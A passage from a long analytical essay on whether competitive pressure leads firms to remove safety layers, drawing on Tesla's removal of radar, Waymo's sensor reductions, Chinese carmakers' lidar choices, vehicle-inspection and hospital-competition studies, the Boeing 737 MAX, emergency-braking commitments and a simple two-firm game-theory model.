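A simplified example shows why this is difficult. Suppose a camera system puts the nearest vehicle 100 metres ahead, with a typical error of 10 metres, while the radar's typical error is 1 metre. A standard way to combine two measurements is to weight each by one over its squared error, which gives the radar 99% of the weight and reduces the combined error to just under 1 metre. But if the radar's echo actually comes from an overhead sign 60 metres away, the same rule gives:

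0.99 × 60 + 0.01 × 100 ≈ 60 metres

The combined estimate is now 40 metres off, much worse than the camera's alone, and the car may brake unnecessarily. Well-designed software would reject the echo because the sensors disagree by four times the camera's typical error. But radar is most useful in conditions such as fog, when the camera is least able to check it. The camera's error might then grow to 40 metres, and the same disagreement would look normal.

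In principle, a second sensor need not make a system worse, because the software can ignore it when it is unreliable. The dispute is about how well real software can tell when a sensor is unreliable.

### Tesla's case for cameras

Tesla set out much of its reasoning at a public event in April 2019, which Miller describes. Elon Musk, its chief executive, called lidar "a fool's errand". Andrej Karpathy, then the company's head of AI, argued that people drive using their eyes and brains, and that signs, signals and road markings are designed for vision. He concluded that a car with cameras and a capable enough neural network, an AI model that learns patterns from examples, should be able to drive too. Both men were arguing against lidar, and Tesla's cars still had radar at the time.

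Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* quotes private messages in which Musk told the outlet's editor that "vision has become so good that radar actually reduces signal/noise" and that cameras alone would probably be safer. He conceded that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better still, but said no such radar existed when Tesla removed radar from its cars. The editor replied that suitable radars were already available, and Musk did not respond to that.

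Tesla also believed that training a single vision system would work better than reconciling cameras with radar. Karpathy told a computer vision conference in June 2021 that the company had trained its network on more than 1.5 petabytes of video, labelled by people and with the help of radar data. He said the resulting camera-only system significantly outperformed the older one, which combined cameras and radar. But the new system had also been trained differently, so some of the improvement may have come from better training rather than from removing radar. A fairer test would also have measured the new network with radar input.

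Cost was also part of the case. Cameras are cheap enough to put on every car, so every car can collect video for training. Miller reports that by 2019 Tesla had gathered more than a billion miles of data from cars with Autopilot, compared with about 10 million for Waymo. Tesla believed cheaper cars would lead to more sales, more data and a better product, which would then increase sales further.

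Kilian Weinberger, a computer vision researcher at Cornell University, told IEEE Spectrum that Tesla's justification for dropping radar made sense and that cameras had narrowed the gap with lidar in judging depth. But he also said that extra data brings diminishing returns, because some situations are too rare to train for. Marc Pollefeys of ETH Zurich, who has worked on camera-based driving, thought that data alone would not take a system from mostly working to almost never failing. He also thought that three different sensors were very unlikely to make the same mistake at once. That is true of mistakes caused by glare, but less true of errors in the software that all three share. For example, Uber's car detected Elaine Herzberg with both radar and lidar and still failed to brake in time.

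Miller cites two fatal crashes in Florida, in 2016 and 2019, in which Teslas on Autopilot drove into the sides of white trailers, as evidence of the limits of vision. Tesla was still using its old radar at the time, and it did not prevent either crash, so they are also evidence of that radar's limits.

### Objections from Tesla's engineers

For a 2023 investigation, The Washington Post interviewed nearly a dozen former employees, test drivers, safety officials and other experts. InsideEVs recounts that some engineers were "aghast" at the plan to remove radar and asked a trusted former executive how to talk Musk out of it. They feared crashes if raindrops or bright sunlight obscured the cameras, but Musk overruled them.

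The same people said that crashes and near misses increased after the change. They spoke anonymously for fear of retribution, and InsideEVs gives no figures for the increase. Their account is better evidence of what engineers warned about than of how much harm followed, since a former employee can remember an argument clearly without knowing the fleet's crash rate.

### Complaints about phantom braking

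The earliest public numbers were for false alarms rather than missed hazards. Owners complained of "phantom braking", when a car suddenly slows for no visible reason. The Washington Post's *Tesla drivers report a surge in ‘phantom braking’* (2022) counted 107 such complaints to NHTSA in three months, compared with 34 in the previous 22 months. The monthly rate rose from about 1.5 to about 36.

Growth in the number of Teslas can explain only a small part of the increase, because the number on the road grew by far less than 23-fold, even though sales were rising quickly. Publicity is a more serious confounder. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Tesla ‘phantom braking’ issue is focus of federal safety probe* (2022) reported about 250 more complaints in the two weeks after the Post's article appeared. The weekly rate had jumped about 15-fold, and the cars themselves are very unlikely to have worsened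 that much in two weeks.

In October 2021 Tesla recalled a version of FSD because a software update was triggering false emergency braking, and complaints soared afterwards. The recall might have contributed to the increase by drawing attention to false braking, and the faulty update may have been one cause of the braking itself. The Post's article cannot have caused the increase, because it was published later. Tesla had been removing radar from new cars since May, about six months before the surge, so the removal alone does not explain the timing well.

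Other comparisons suggest, but do not prove, that radar reduces phantom braking. Teslas attracted far more of these complaints than other makers' cars, most of which used radar. One owner told the Post that phantom braking had been very rare in his 2017 Model X but happened every day in his camera-only Model Y. Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, explained that other companies cross-check different types of sensor before deciding that a hazard is real. His point is compatible with Musk's, because radar's effect on false alarms depends on how the system combines it with the cameras.

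NHTSA began investigating unexpected braking in Teslas in February 2022. *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022) cites 354 complaints over nine months about an estimated 416,000 cars. By 4 May, when NHTSA (2022) wrote to Tesla for information, it had received 758 complaints. The agency closed the case four years later without requiring Tesla to do anything. Its closing summary, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), covers 695,000 cars and about 25,900 incidents, most from Tesla's own records. NHTSA found no collisions. In a typical incident, the car lost 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds, often on a sunny road with shadows across it.

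The closing summary supports parts of both explanations. Tesla's data showed some behaviour that "aligned with the transition" from radar and cameras to cameras alone, though NHTSA did not say how strong the pattern was. Complaints also rose around the time of the recall, the opening of the investigation and press coverage. After Tesla released software updates in February and March 2022, reports eventually fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026.

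Tesla therefore seems to have greatly reduced phantom braking without restoring radar, which counts in its favour. The real decline may be smaller than the reported one, because publicity encourages owners to report a new problem and they later tire of reporting it. The changes that reduced false alarms may also have caused the system to miss more hazards, a trade-off that NHTSA later asked about in its investigation of crashes in poor visibility.

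### Safety ratings

The removal of radar immediately hurt Tesla commercially. NHTSA stopped crediting the new Model 3 and Model Y on its website with several features, including automatic emergency braking. Consumer Reports then withdrew its "Top Pick" status from cars built after 27 April 2021, Krisher reported. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, withdrew its highest award from cars without radar.

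Both organisations made these decisions because nobody had yet confirmed that the safety features required for their top ratings worked without radar, not because the cars had failed tests. They restored the endorsements later in 2021, once the IIHS had tested the camera-only cars. In Australia, ANCAP, the region's crash-testing programme, gave the Model Y the highest score for safety assistance in 2022, according to WhichCar's *Tesla*.

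The restored ratings are good evidence that cameras can handle the standard emergency-braking tests. They are weak evidence of how cameras perform in glare and fog, because testers need repeatable conditions and normally test in clear air. A manufacturer could therefore remove a sensor that matters mainly in bad visibility and still regain every rating it had lost.

### Crashes in poor visibility

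In October 2024, NHTSA opened a preliminary inquiry into four crashes involving FSD in reduced visibility, the danger that had worried Tesla's engineers. On 18 March 2026, it upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, the stage at which it decides whether to seek a recall. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers about 3.2 million cars. It lists nine crashes, in which one person died and another was injured, and six more recent incidents that the agency planned to examine.

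NHTSA is investigating whether FSD fails to recognise that poor visibility has degraded its performance, and fails to warn the driver properly. Tesla developed software for this purpose, which NHTSA calls a degradation detection system, when it began moving away from radar in 2021. The absence of radar is not itself the alleged defect, so if the agency finds a defect, Tesla might be able to fix it with better warnings and no new sensor.

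In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the software either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until just before impact. Tesla's records included further crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Radar is well suited to detecting a vehicle ahead, so its removal is relevant to these crashes. But NHTSA has not said that radar would have prevented any of them, and nobody has published a reconstruction with radar like the one Volvo made of its braking system after the Uber crash.

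The fatal crash happened in Arizona on 28 November 2023. *特斯拉就首例FSD行人致命事故达成和解，NHTSA调查持续深入* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reported that Johna Story, 71, had got out of a car to help direct traffic after an earlier accident in heavy sun glare. A Model Y using FSD struck and killed her. Tesla settled her daughter's lawsuit in June 2026 on undisclosed terms.

Tesla reported this crash to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the degradation detection system the next day. The company concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had already had it.

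Glare can blind the driver as well as the cameras. A warning works as a backup only if the driver can see the hazard and has time to react, and a low sun may dazzle a driver who has been looking away from the road. Glare does not affect radar, but without radar it can cause a common-cause failure of the two remaining layers, the cameras and the driver.

The file lists nine crashes but does not include the miles driven in fog or glare, with or without radar, so it cannot be used to determine how dangerous FSD is in those conditions. The count may also be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data prevented it from identifying all crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting for some periods.

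### The "Radar Saves Us" document

On 2 July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests in its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). One names an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the company had submitted earlier in the investigation. The agency considers the document relevant to changes in the degradation detection system and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of camera-only driving. NHTSA asked for all related messages, meeting notes, technical reports and test records.

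The document's contents are not public. Electrek argues that it "almost certainly" contains an analysis showing that radar catches hazards that cameras miss. That is a reasonable guess from the title, but the document might instead describe a handful of incidents or record an argument that other engineers later rebutted. Its significance would also depend on who wrote it and when. An analysis from before May 2021 would show what Tesla knew when it removed radar, while a later one would bear on its decision to continue without it.

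NHTSA's other requests may prove more informative. The agency asked for any tests in poor visibility before and after the 2021 change, FSD's detection range in fog, smoke and glare, and monthly mileage since July 2024. It also asked why Tesla had changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. If the alert was sounding too often, a less noticeable one might annoy drivers less, but it would also weaken the safeguard that Tesla had introduced as it dropped radar. The agency also questioned 15 public statements, including Musk's claim that FSD "can operate in all conditions".

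Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. A week earlier, the company requested more time for eight of the 24 questions, including those about "Radar Saves Us" and the tests around the 2021 change. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline for these eight to 23 September. The public may not see the answers even after NHTSA receives them. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that Tesla requested confidentiality for the whole of an earlier reply, so no public version exists. *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (2026), an AI-generated article from the Chinese outlet 试驾备忘录, described the investigation as still continuing on 5 December 2026 and mentioned no finding or recall.

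### Waymo's fewer sensors

Waymo has also cut sensors, but it kept cameras, lidar and radar. Its fifth-generation car had 29 cameras, five lidars and six radars, while the sixth generation, announced in August 2024, has 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars. Miller attributes the reduction partly to Waymo's greater use of neural networks, which get more out of each sensor. Waymo also had an incentive to save money, although lidar was becoming much cheaper. An early automotive unit cost more than $75,000 in 2007, and by 2020 the same manufacturer was selling some lidars for about $500 at production volumes.

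Removing one of many cameras reduces sensor diversity less than removing the only radar. An extra camera may cover a blind spot, but it adds little protection against glare or fog. Waymo's reduction looks far more drastic than Tesla's by sensor count, even though Tesla's reduced diversity more.

The companies' safety figures are tempting to compare:

| Fleet | Human supervision | Reported result | Comparison group |
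|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo robotaxis, through June 2026 | No driver | 82% fewer injury crashes, over more than 270 million miles | Comparable human drivers |
| Tesla cars using FSD, 12 months to late 2025 | The owner, at all times | One major collision per 2.9 million miles, about 82% fewer | Average US drivers |
| Tesla's robotaxi pilot in Austin, first month after its launch in June 2025 | A safety monitor in the passenger seat | Three crashes in about 7,000 miles | None |

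Waymo's figure comes from its own analysis, which Fortune reported in November 2026, and the Tesla figures are in Miller's article. The two 82% reductions do not mean the systems are equally safe. Waymo's cars drive without anyone ready to take over, while an attentive Tesla owner may prevent crashes that FSD would have caused. The companies also count different kinds of crash. Waymo compares its cars with similar human driving, whereas Tesla's comparison with the average US driver includes older cars and harder roads.

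Miller treats the Austin result as evidence that cameras alone do worse than several types of sensor together. Three crashes are too few to establish this. If crashes occur at random, a count of three is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one per 800 miles to one per 11,000. Companies must also report minor bumps that ordinary drivers never report, so comparing these crashes with statistics for human drivers exaggerates the difference.

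Better data on Austin would still not isolate the effect of the sensors, because Waymo's cars also use detailed maps, operate in chosen areas and have had years of driverless development. Much of Waymo's mileage comes from older cars, which have more sensors, so its record cannot yet show whether the reduction was harmless. The record does show that a company can operate at scale with three types of sensor, and can cut the number of sensors while keeping all three types.

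Tesla probably holds the best evidence on radar. In spring 2021 it built nearly identical cars weeks apart, some with radar and some without, and then switched off radar in cars whose earlier behaviour it had recorded. Comparing the same models on similar roads before and after the switch would remove many of the differences between Tesla and Waymo, such as cities, duties and levels of supervision. Software updates during the same months would complicate the comparison, but far less than those differences do.

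### Lidar in China's price war

Intense price competition among China's carmakers since 2023 has led some to drop lidar from more expensive cars, even as competition on features has added sensors to some cheap ones. XPeng was among the first to sell a mass-produced car with lidar, in 2021, but left it out of the P7+, launched in November 2024, in favour of a system built around cameras. Unlike Tesla, XPeng kept radar. BYD announced in February 2025 that it would offer its driver-assistance system across its range, including a car that cost about 70,000 yuan (under $10,000). The cheapest version of the system had five radars but no lidar.

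Unlike XPeng, Xiaomi expanded its use of lidar. Its entry-level SU7 had none, and in March 2025 one of these cars crashed into a barrier at a motorway construction site shortly after using driver assistance, killing three people. That June the company launched the YU7 with lidar on every version. Xiaomi may have been responding to the crash, but it must have designed most of the car earlier, and lidar was already becoming cheaper. According to 试驾备忘录, cars costing around 100,000 yuan were beginning to carry lidar by late 2026.

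Regulation became stricter during the same period. In April 2025 China's industry ministry told carmakers not to exaggerate what driver assistance could do and tightened control over software updates. In September it published draft mandatory safety requirements, including monitoring of the driver's attention. Stricter rules, cheaper sensors and public concern after the Xiaomi crash all encouraged carmakers to add protection at about the same time, so the spread of lidar is not evidence of what competition alone would have done. The Chinese cases do show that a price war does not always lead carmakers to remove sensors, since lidar can also be a selling point.

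### Rivals, the chip shortage and other explanations

No public document shows that Tesla removed radar in response to a particular rival. Most other developers of self-driving cars were keeping several types of sensor, so Tesla was not copying them. Competition could still have encouraged Tesla to remove radar so it could lower prices, because it expected more sales to give it a lead in data. But a firm without rivals would also have wanted the saving.

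The 2021 chip shortage is a strong alternative explanation for the timing. Carmakers were cutting production because they could not get enough parts, and radar units need chips. Just Auto, citing the Post's investigation, writes that radar was expensive and that Musk became determined to reduce the cost while the supply chain was "falling apart". A company that could build more cars by leaving out a scarce part had an obvious reason to do so, whatever its engineers thought about noise.

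The chip shortage may have determined when Tesla began removing radar, but it does not explain the company's later decisions. Disabling radar in cars that already had it saved no chips, and Tesla did not return to its old sensor arrangement when supplies recovered. Both decisions fit Musk's stated belief that cameras worked better alone. They also fit a wish to maintain one version of the software for the whole fleet, which would save money and engineering time.

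Tesla replaced radar with better-trained vision and a system for detecting when the cameras could not see. The replacement seems adequate in ordinary conditions, judging by the ratings and the decline in phantom braking. The evidence is much less favourable for glare, fog and dust, since the detection system failed to give timely warnings in the crashes that NHTSA reviewed. Engineers reportedly raised objections about these same conditions before Tesla decided to remove radar, whereas Robbie Miller sent his email at Uber months after the company had halved its crews. If the Post's sources are right, Tesla removed radar knowing the danger.

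Accounts differ on whether Tesla has brought radar back. Miller writes that Tesla quietly reintroduced a high-resolution unit in late 2023 and fed its signals into the driving software. InsideEVs also mentions a new radar in cars with Tesla's latest computer. But NHTSA, after reviewing material from the company, described FSD in March 2026 as relying exclusively on cameras. Both could be true if some cars carry a radar that FSD does not use, in which case the radar would not restore redundancy to FSD.

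High-resolution radar is now easier to buy, which weakens Musk's stated reason for doing without it. Tesla's earlier promises may be another obstacle to bringing radar back. It has sold FSD for years on the understanding that customers' cars would eventually drive themselves, and it has already committed to free computer upgrades for some of those cars. If Tesla said that self-driving needed radar, owners of cars without it could reasonably ask the company to install it.

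## Statistical studies and inquiries from other industries

Uber and Tesla are only two companies. In industries with many firms, economists can compare those that have close rivals with those that don't, and can sometimes see what a firm does when a rival arrives. Although the industries below don't make AI systems, several of the studies measure something close to a safety layer, such as an independent check or the care taken before work is released.

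### Vehicle inspections in New York and Chile

New York State licenses private garages to test cars' emissions. During the years economists have studied, the state fixed the price at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages could not compete by charging less, but they could by passing cars that should have failed. The people who breathe the exhaust have no say in the test, while drivers want a pass and garages want the drivers' repair business, which is worth far more than the fee.

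In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) analysed 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 stations from 2007 to 2010. They counted how many other stations were within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks, of each one. Each additional nearby station raised the chance of a pass by 0.07 percentage points, or 0.09 after they controlled for the neighbourhood and the car's model, age and mileage. Since 93% of cars passed, this amounts to about one extra pass for every 100 cars that would otherwise have failed. They also found that drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same station the following year, so stations lost customers by being strict.

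The researchers could not observe cheating, so they looked at which cars showed the effect. A mechanic can erase the fault codes in a car's computer, but this also resets indicators that show whether the car has completed its self-checks. The test allowed two unset indicators on cars from model year 2000 or earlier and only one on newer cars, which made the older cars easier to pass dishonestly. Each extra neighbour raised the pass rate by about 0.25 points for the older cars and had almost no effect for the newer ones. This fits cheating well, although older cars also fail more often, so their pass rate has more room to rise for any reason.

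A second comparison is less convincing. Some organisations, such as utilities and city governments, run stations that test only their own vehicles and have no customers to lose. Bennett and colleagues report that these stations did not become more lenient when they had more neighbours, but their pass rates fell by about 0.8 points per neighbour, a much larger change than the main result. If competition were the only difference between busy and quiet locations, these pass rates should not have changed.

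Research in Chile suggests why the New York effect is tiny. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) studied towns where the government decides how many inspection companies may operate. About half of these local markets had only one. The study used more than 15 million inspections of older vehicles to compare the same car at the same station before and after a competitor opened. The share of cars passing the whole inspection rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The share passing the emissions part rose by about 5 points from 90%, so about half as many cars failed it.

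Most of the change came with the first competitor, and later ones added little. When Barahona and colleagues applied the New York method to Santiago, where stations already had several competitors, they found virtually no effect. A small effect from one more rival is therefore poor evidence that competition is harmless, because standards may already have fallen when the first rival arrived. This caution applies to AI, where the leading developers have had several rivals for years.

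The Chilean study also has weaknesses. Only 13 markets gained a competitor, and the government chose them mainly because they had more vehicles to inspect. The estimates are smaller and less precise without a separate long-term trend for each station. The study also reports that fine-particle pollution rose by about 20% after a competitor entered, but this finding is based on seven markets, and the effect faded after two years. The increase is surprisingly large, given that cars are only one source of such particles.

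Their result for accidents may be more informative. Stations also became more lenient about brakes, steering and other safety items, but the researchers found no increase in crashes. They suggest that drivers learn about a fault even when the station passes the car, and then repair it or drive more carefully. Drivers have a much stronger reason to fix their own brakes than to fix an exhaust that harms strangers.

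### Races to publish protein structures

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. The archive scores each structure on how well the proposed shape fits the experimental data. These scores let researchers measure how carefully a team worked, separately from how important its discovery was.

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, examined about 16,000 protein structures from university and company laboratories. They predicted how many citations each would attract, using only facts scientists could have known before they started, such as how much others had already written about the protein. They then compared promising structures, at the 90th percentile of predicted citations, with unpromising ones at the 10th. The promising structures were about 60% more likely to involve two teams working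 on the same protein at once. They also took about two and a half months less to finish and were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

Part of the quality gap may arise because promising proteins are harder to work on, but allowing for their size and complexity reduced the gap by only a tenth. Hill and Stein also looked at publicly funded groups whose job was to map a wide variety of proteins and who published only about a fifth of their structures in journals. If difficulty explained the whole gap, the quality of these groups' structures should have fallen just as steeply as proteins became more promising. It fell less steeply. Subtracting their decline from that of the other laboratories leaves a gap of 0.4 standard deviations, which Hill and Stein regard as a cautious estimate of the effect of competition.

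The evidence from actual races is weaker. Scientists who turned out to have a competitor finished about five months sooner, but their protein structures were not measurably worse. Hill and Stein argue that scientists respond to the risk of a rival, and that many who feared one turned out to be working alone. To get around this problem, they compared human proteins with those of other species, which attract less competition. Their estimate implies that being certain of a race would lower quality by seven standard deviations. They warn that this extrapolates far beyond their data, but the size of the figure also suggests that the structures of human proteins may differ in quality for reasons other than racing.

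A survey experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of competition. Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project with promising early results. They told some that a rival team was very likely to be doing the same work, and others that this was very unlikely. Those who expected a rival planned to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for the others, and scored 3.4% lower on an index of planned checks that included repeating key experiments and reviewing the analysis. More than 8,000 replies from other fields showed a broadly similar pattern. These were stated intentions, and fewer than one in ten of the scientists contacted replied. Taken at face value, the answers suggest that competition shortened the planned work by about a third but left most of the checks in place.

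The reward for winning doesn't have to be enormous to have this effect. In a companion study, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025), the same economists found that losing teams received 21% fewer citations than winners. Later teams usually repaired the rushed structures by repeating the experiments, which Hill and Stein estimate has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. Such repairs are possible because a poor structure mostly wastes money and time, whereas a car missing a safety layer can kill someone before the layer is replaced.

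### Hospital competition in England

In 2006 England's National Health Service (NHS) gave patients the right to choose their hospital for planned treatment. It paid hospitals a fixed price for each procedure, so they could earn more by attracting more patients but could not compete on price.

*Does Hospital Competition Save Lives?* (Cooper, Gibbons and colleagues, 2011) tested whether care improved faster after the reform in areas with more hospitals to choose from. It measured deaths within 30 days of a heart attack, which are easy to count and hard for a hospital to manipulate. Patients having a heart attack also don't compare hospitals, so a hospital's results don't depend on which patients chose it. Before the reform, death rates were falling at similar speeds in areas with more and less competition. Afterwards, the death rate fell 0.31 percentage points a year faster for each standard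 deviation of additional competition, against an average of about 14%.

A second group of economists reached a similar result. They found that heart-attack survival was 2.3 percentage points higher at the hospitals facing the most competition than at those facing the least, according to the American Economic Association's *When hospitals compete, do patients win?* (2016). Deaths from all causes showed a similar gap, and the hospitals with more competition had not measurably increased their spending.

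Pollock, Macfarlane and colleagues (2011), in *No evidence that patient choice in the NHS saves lives*, rejected the conclusion that choice had caused the improvement. According to Queen Mary, University of London's *Government claim that patient choice improves healthcare is based on flawed research*, their central objection was that Cooper's team had not explained why choice in planned surgery should help someone having a heart attack. Cooper and colleagues do propose that competition leads to better management, which improves the whole hospital. This is plausible, but the research they cite for each step is correlational. It found that English hospitals with more rivals had better management, and that better-managed hospitals had fewer heart-attack deaths.

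Later work on the treatments that hospitals actually competed for had less favourable results. Moscelli, Gravelle and Siciliani (2021), in *Hospital competition and quality for non-emergency patients in the English NHS*, found that after the same reform, public hospitals with more rivals provided lower-quality hip and knee replacements and made patients wait longer for them. They think this was probably because the fixed prices caused larger losses on these operations, so hospitals had little to gain from attracting more such patients. Cooper and colleagues describe a similar case in California, where competition was associated with more deaths among heart-attack patients in Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people. The economists who studied that case thought Medicare was paying too little.

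Evidence from an earlier English reform supports the same conclusion. In the 1990s, hospitals competed on price as well as quality for contracts with local health authorities. Heart-attack deaths were higher where competition was stronger, possibly because hospitals moved resources towards shortening waiting lists, which outsiders could see more easily.

### Buyers, prices and bystanders

Competitive pressure therefore made vehicle inspections more lenient and probably made English emergency care better. New York and England both fixed prices, so fixed prices alone cannot explain the difference. When prices are fixed, providers compete on whatever else their customers want, which is a certificate for drivers and survival for patients.

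| Setting | What firms or teams competed on | Who bears most of the harm | Change with more competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions tests, New York and Chile | Chance of a pass, at a fixed price | People who breathe the air | More cars passed |
| Safety inspections, Chile | Chance of a pass, at a fixed price | Drivers and other road users | More cars passed, no measured rise in crashes |
| Protein structures | Being first | Later researchers | Faster work, probably lower quality |
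| Heart attacks, England after 2006 | Reputation and waiting times, at a fixed price | Patients | Fewer deaths, cause disputed |
| Hip and knee replacements, England after 2006 | The same, but probably at a loss | Patients | Lower quality |
| Heart attacks, England in the 1990s | Price and visible services | Patients | More deaths |

Making quality visible helps only if someone rewards it. The Protein Data Bank publishes quality scores for every structure, but scientists still had reason to rush because journals and colleagues gave extra credit for being first. By contrast, English family doctors referred many patients to the same hospitals and could learn which ones did well.

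The safeguards on a language model most resemble an emissions test, because a user notices a refusal or a delay immediately, while much of the harm from a dangerous answer may fall on someone else. Emergency braking in a car is a mixed case, since it protects both the buyer and pedestrians. These comparisons suggest which safety layers are most at risk, but they cannot be used to estimate how large the effect would be for AI.

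### The Boeing 737 MAX

Statistical studies show patterns across many firms but give little evidence of how a particular decision was made. The inquiries into Boeing's 737 MAX, whose two crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 killed 346 people, had access to the company's internal records. In both crashes, a sensor gave a false reading of the aircraft's angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In response, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

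Boeing removed a cross-check from MCAS during development. In the original design, MCAS acted only if the angle of attack and a separate measurement of acceleration both indicated an extreme manoeuvre. In 2016 Boeing extended the software to low speeds and dropped the acceleration condition, because acceleration is not a useful signal there. It also allowed MCAS to move the tail's control surface about four times as far. Boeing did not replace the acceleration check with a comparison of the two angle-of-attack sensors, although this was feasible, since its KC-46 military tanker had a version of MCAS that used both sensors. Earlier 737s had no MCAS, so Boeing did not remove the sensor comparison from an existing aircraft.

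The Democratic majority on the US House transportation committee published *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* in September 2020, after an 18-month investigation. Airbus had launched the A320neo, a more fuel-efficient rival to the 737, in December 2010. In July 2011 American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, placed a large order with Airbus, and Boeing launched the MAX the following month. The committee concluded that the pressure to compete with Airbus led to extensive efforts to cut costs, stay on schedule and avoid slowing production.

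The committee's evidence connects commercial goals to MCAS most closely on pilot training. Boeing wanted airlines to be able to move their 737 pilots to the MAX without simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required that training. Minutes from 2013 record a concern that calling MCAS a new function could lead to more certification work and training, so staff proposed describing it outside the company as an addition to an existing system.

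People inside Boeing also noticed the danger before the crashes. In a 2012 simulator session, a test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended MCAS activation and judged the result catastrophic. In 2015 an engineer identified the precise weakness when he or she asked whether the system was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor.

The claim that Airbus's success caused Boeing to rely on one sensor is an inference. It depends on competition having made the training promise valuable, the promise having made Boeing reluctant to treat MCAS as a major new system, and that reluctance having discouraged a more thorough design. Each step is plausible. But Boeing's safety analysis did not call for a second sensor because Boeing assumed that pilots would correct a faulty activation within about four seconds. Engineers can make such a mistake without competitive pressure, although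 a deadline makes it less likely that anyone will check the assumption.

Boeing later changed MCAS to compare both sensors and stay off if they disagree, and US regulators allowed the aircraft to fly again in November 2020. Airbus was still a strong competitor, so the change, like Uber's restoration of its safety layers, is better evidence that the cross-check was feasible under competition than of why Boeing had left it out. The airlines that bought the MAX could see the fuel savings and the training costs, but they could not have demanded the cross-check because Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

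### Emergency braking in US cars

Competitors can also agree to add a safety layer at the same time. In March 2016, 20 carmakers that together sold 99% of new cars in the United States promised to make automatic emergency braking standard on nearly all their lighter vehicles by September 2022. NHTSA and the IIHS arranged the commitment. It set no penalties for missing the target, but by the end of 2023 all 20 companies had met it for lighter vehicles.

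Automatic braking itself works well. In 2017 Jessica Cicchino of the IIHS compared crash rates for cars of the same models with and without it. Cars with both a collision warning and automatic braking hit the vehicle ahead about half as often. Buyers who paid extra for the system may have been more careful drivers, which would exaggerate the benefit. Her 2022 study of systems that detect pedestrians found about 27% fewer pedestrian crashes, but no reduction on unlit roads at night.

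In principle, a shared deadline removes the disadvantage of acting first, because no company has to raise its prices or risk annoying drivers with false alarms while its rivals wait. The evidence for this is mixed. Toyota and Volvo fitted the system to most of their cars years before the deadline, so the disadvantage evidently didn't stop them, and the IIHS rewarded early adopters with better safety ratings. The deadline probably mattered more to the slower companies, but even for them, its effect is hard to separate from falling sensor prices and from European rules that began to require emergency braking in 2022.

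The commitment also set a low standard. A car could qualify by slowing down in tests at 12 and 25 mph, and it did not have to detect pedestrians. In April 2024 NHTSA issued a much stricter rule, which requires cars to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph and to detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. The rule as issued gave most manufacturers until September 2029, so at the end of 2026 none had to comply.

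The carmakers' main US trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, sued to overturn the rule in January 2025. It had argued that existing technology could not meet the 62 mph requirement and that cars would brake earlier than other drivers expected. The rule would bind every competitor at once, so fear of being undercut cannot easily explain this opposition. However, each company would still have to pay for the safety layer and deal with its false alarms.

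## Mathematical models of races between developers

The carmakers' joint deadline for emergency braking was useful only if some of them would otherwise have gained by leaving the system out. Economists study such incentives with small mathematical models in which a few firms choose how careful to be, and each firm's result depends on the others' choices. These models can show that sensible firms could end up removing a safety layer, and which assumptions lead to that outcome, but they can't show how often real firms do so.

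### Two firms and one safety layer

Suppose two firms compete for a market worth 100. Each has a safety layer that keeps its risk of an accident at 1%, and an accident costs the firm that causes it 200. Removing the layer raises that risk to 5% but lets the firm release its product sooner, which raises its chance of winning the market by 30 percentage points whatever its rival does. If both firms keep the layer or both remove it, each has a 50% chance of winning.

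A firm's expected payoff is its chance of winning times 100, minus its accident risk times 200. If both firms keep the layer, each gets 0.50 × 100 − 0.01 × 200 = 48. If only one firm removes it, that firm gets 0.80 × 100 − 0.05 × 200 = 70, and its rival gets 0.20 × 100 − 0.01 × 200 = 18. The table gives one firm's payoff in each case.

| | Rival keeps its layer | Rival removes its layer |
|---|---|---|
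| Firm keeps its layer | 48 | 18 |
| Firm removes its layer | 70 | 40 |

Removing the layer earns a firm 22 more whatever the rival does, so both remove it and each ends up with 40 instead of 48. Both are worse off because their gains in speed cancel out while the extra accidents remain. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing its own choice alone. Both firms would willingly sign an agreement to keep their layers, but each would then profit from breaking it.

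The result depends on the cost of an accident. Removing the layer brings a firm 30 in expected sales and adds four percentage points of accident risk, so removal loses the firm money if an accident costs it more than 30 / 0.04 = 750.

### Liability, customers and useful safety work

Competition therefore doesn't always erode safety, even in a model this pessimistic. Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield discussed competition and responsible AI development in 2019 without a formal model, but the main conditions that protect a safety layer are easy to express using the numbers above.

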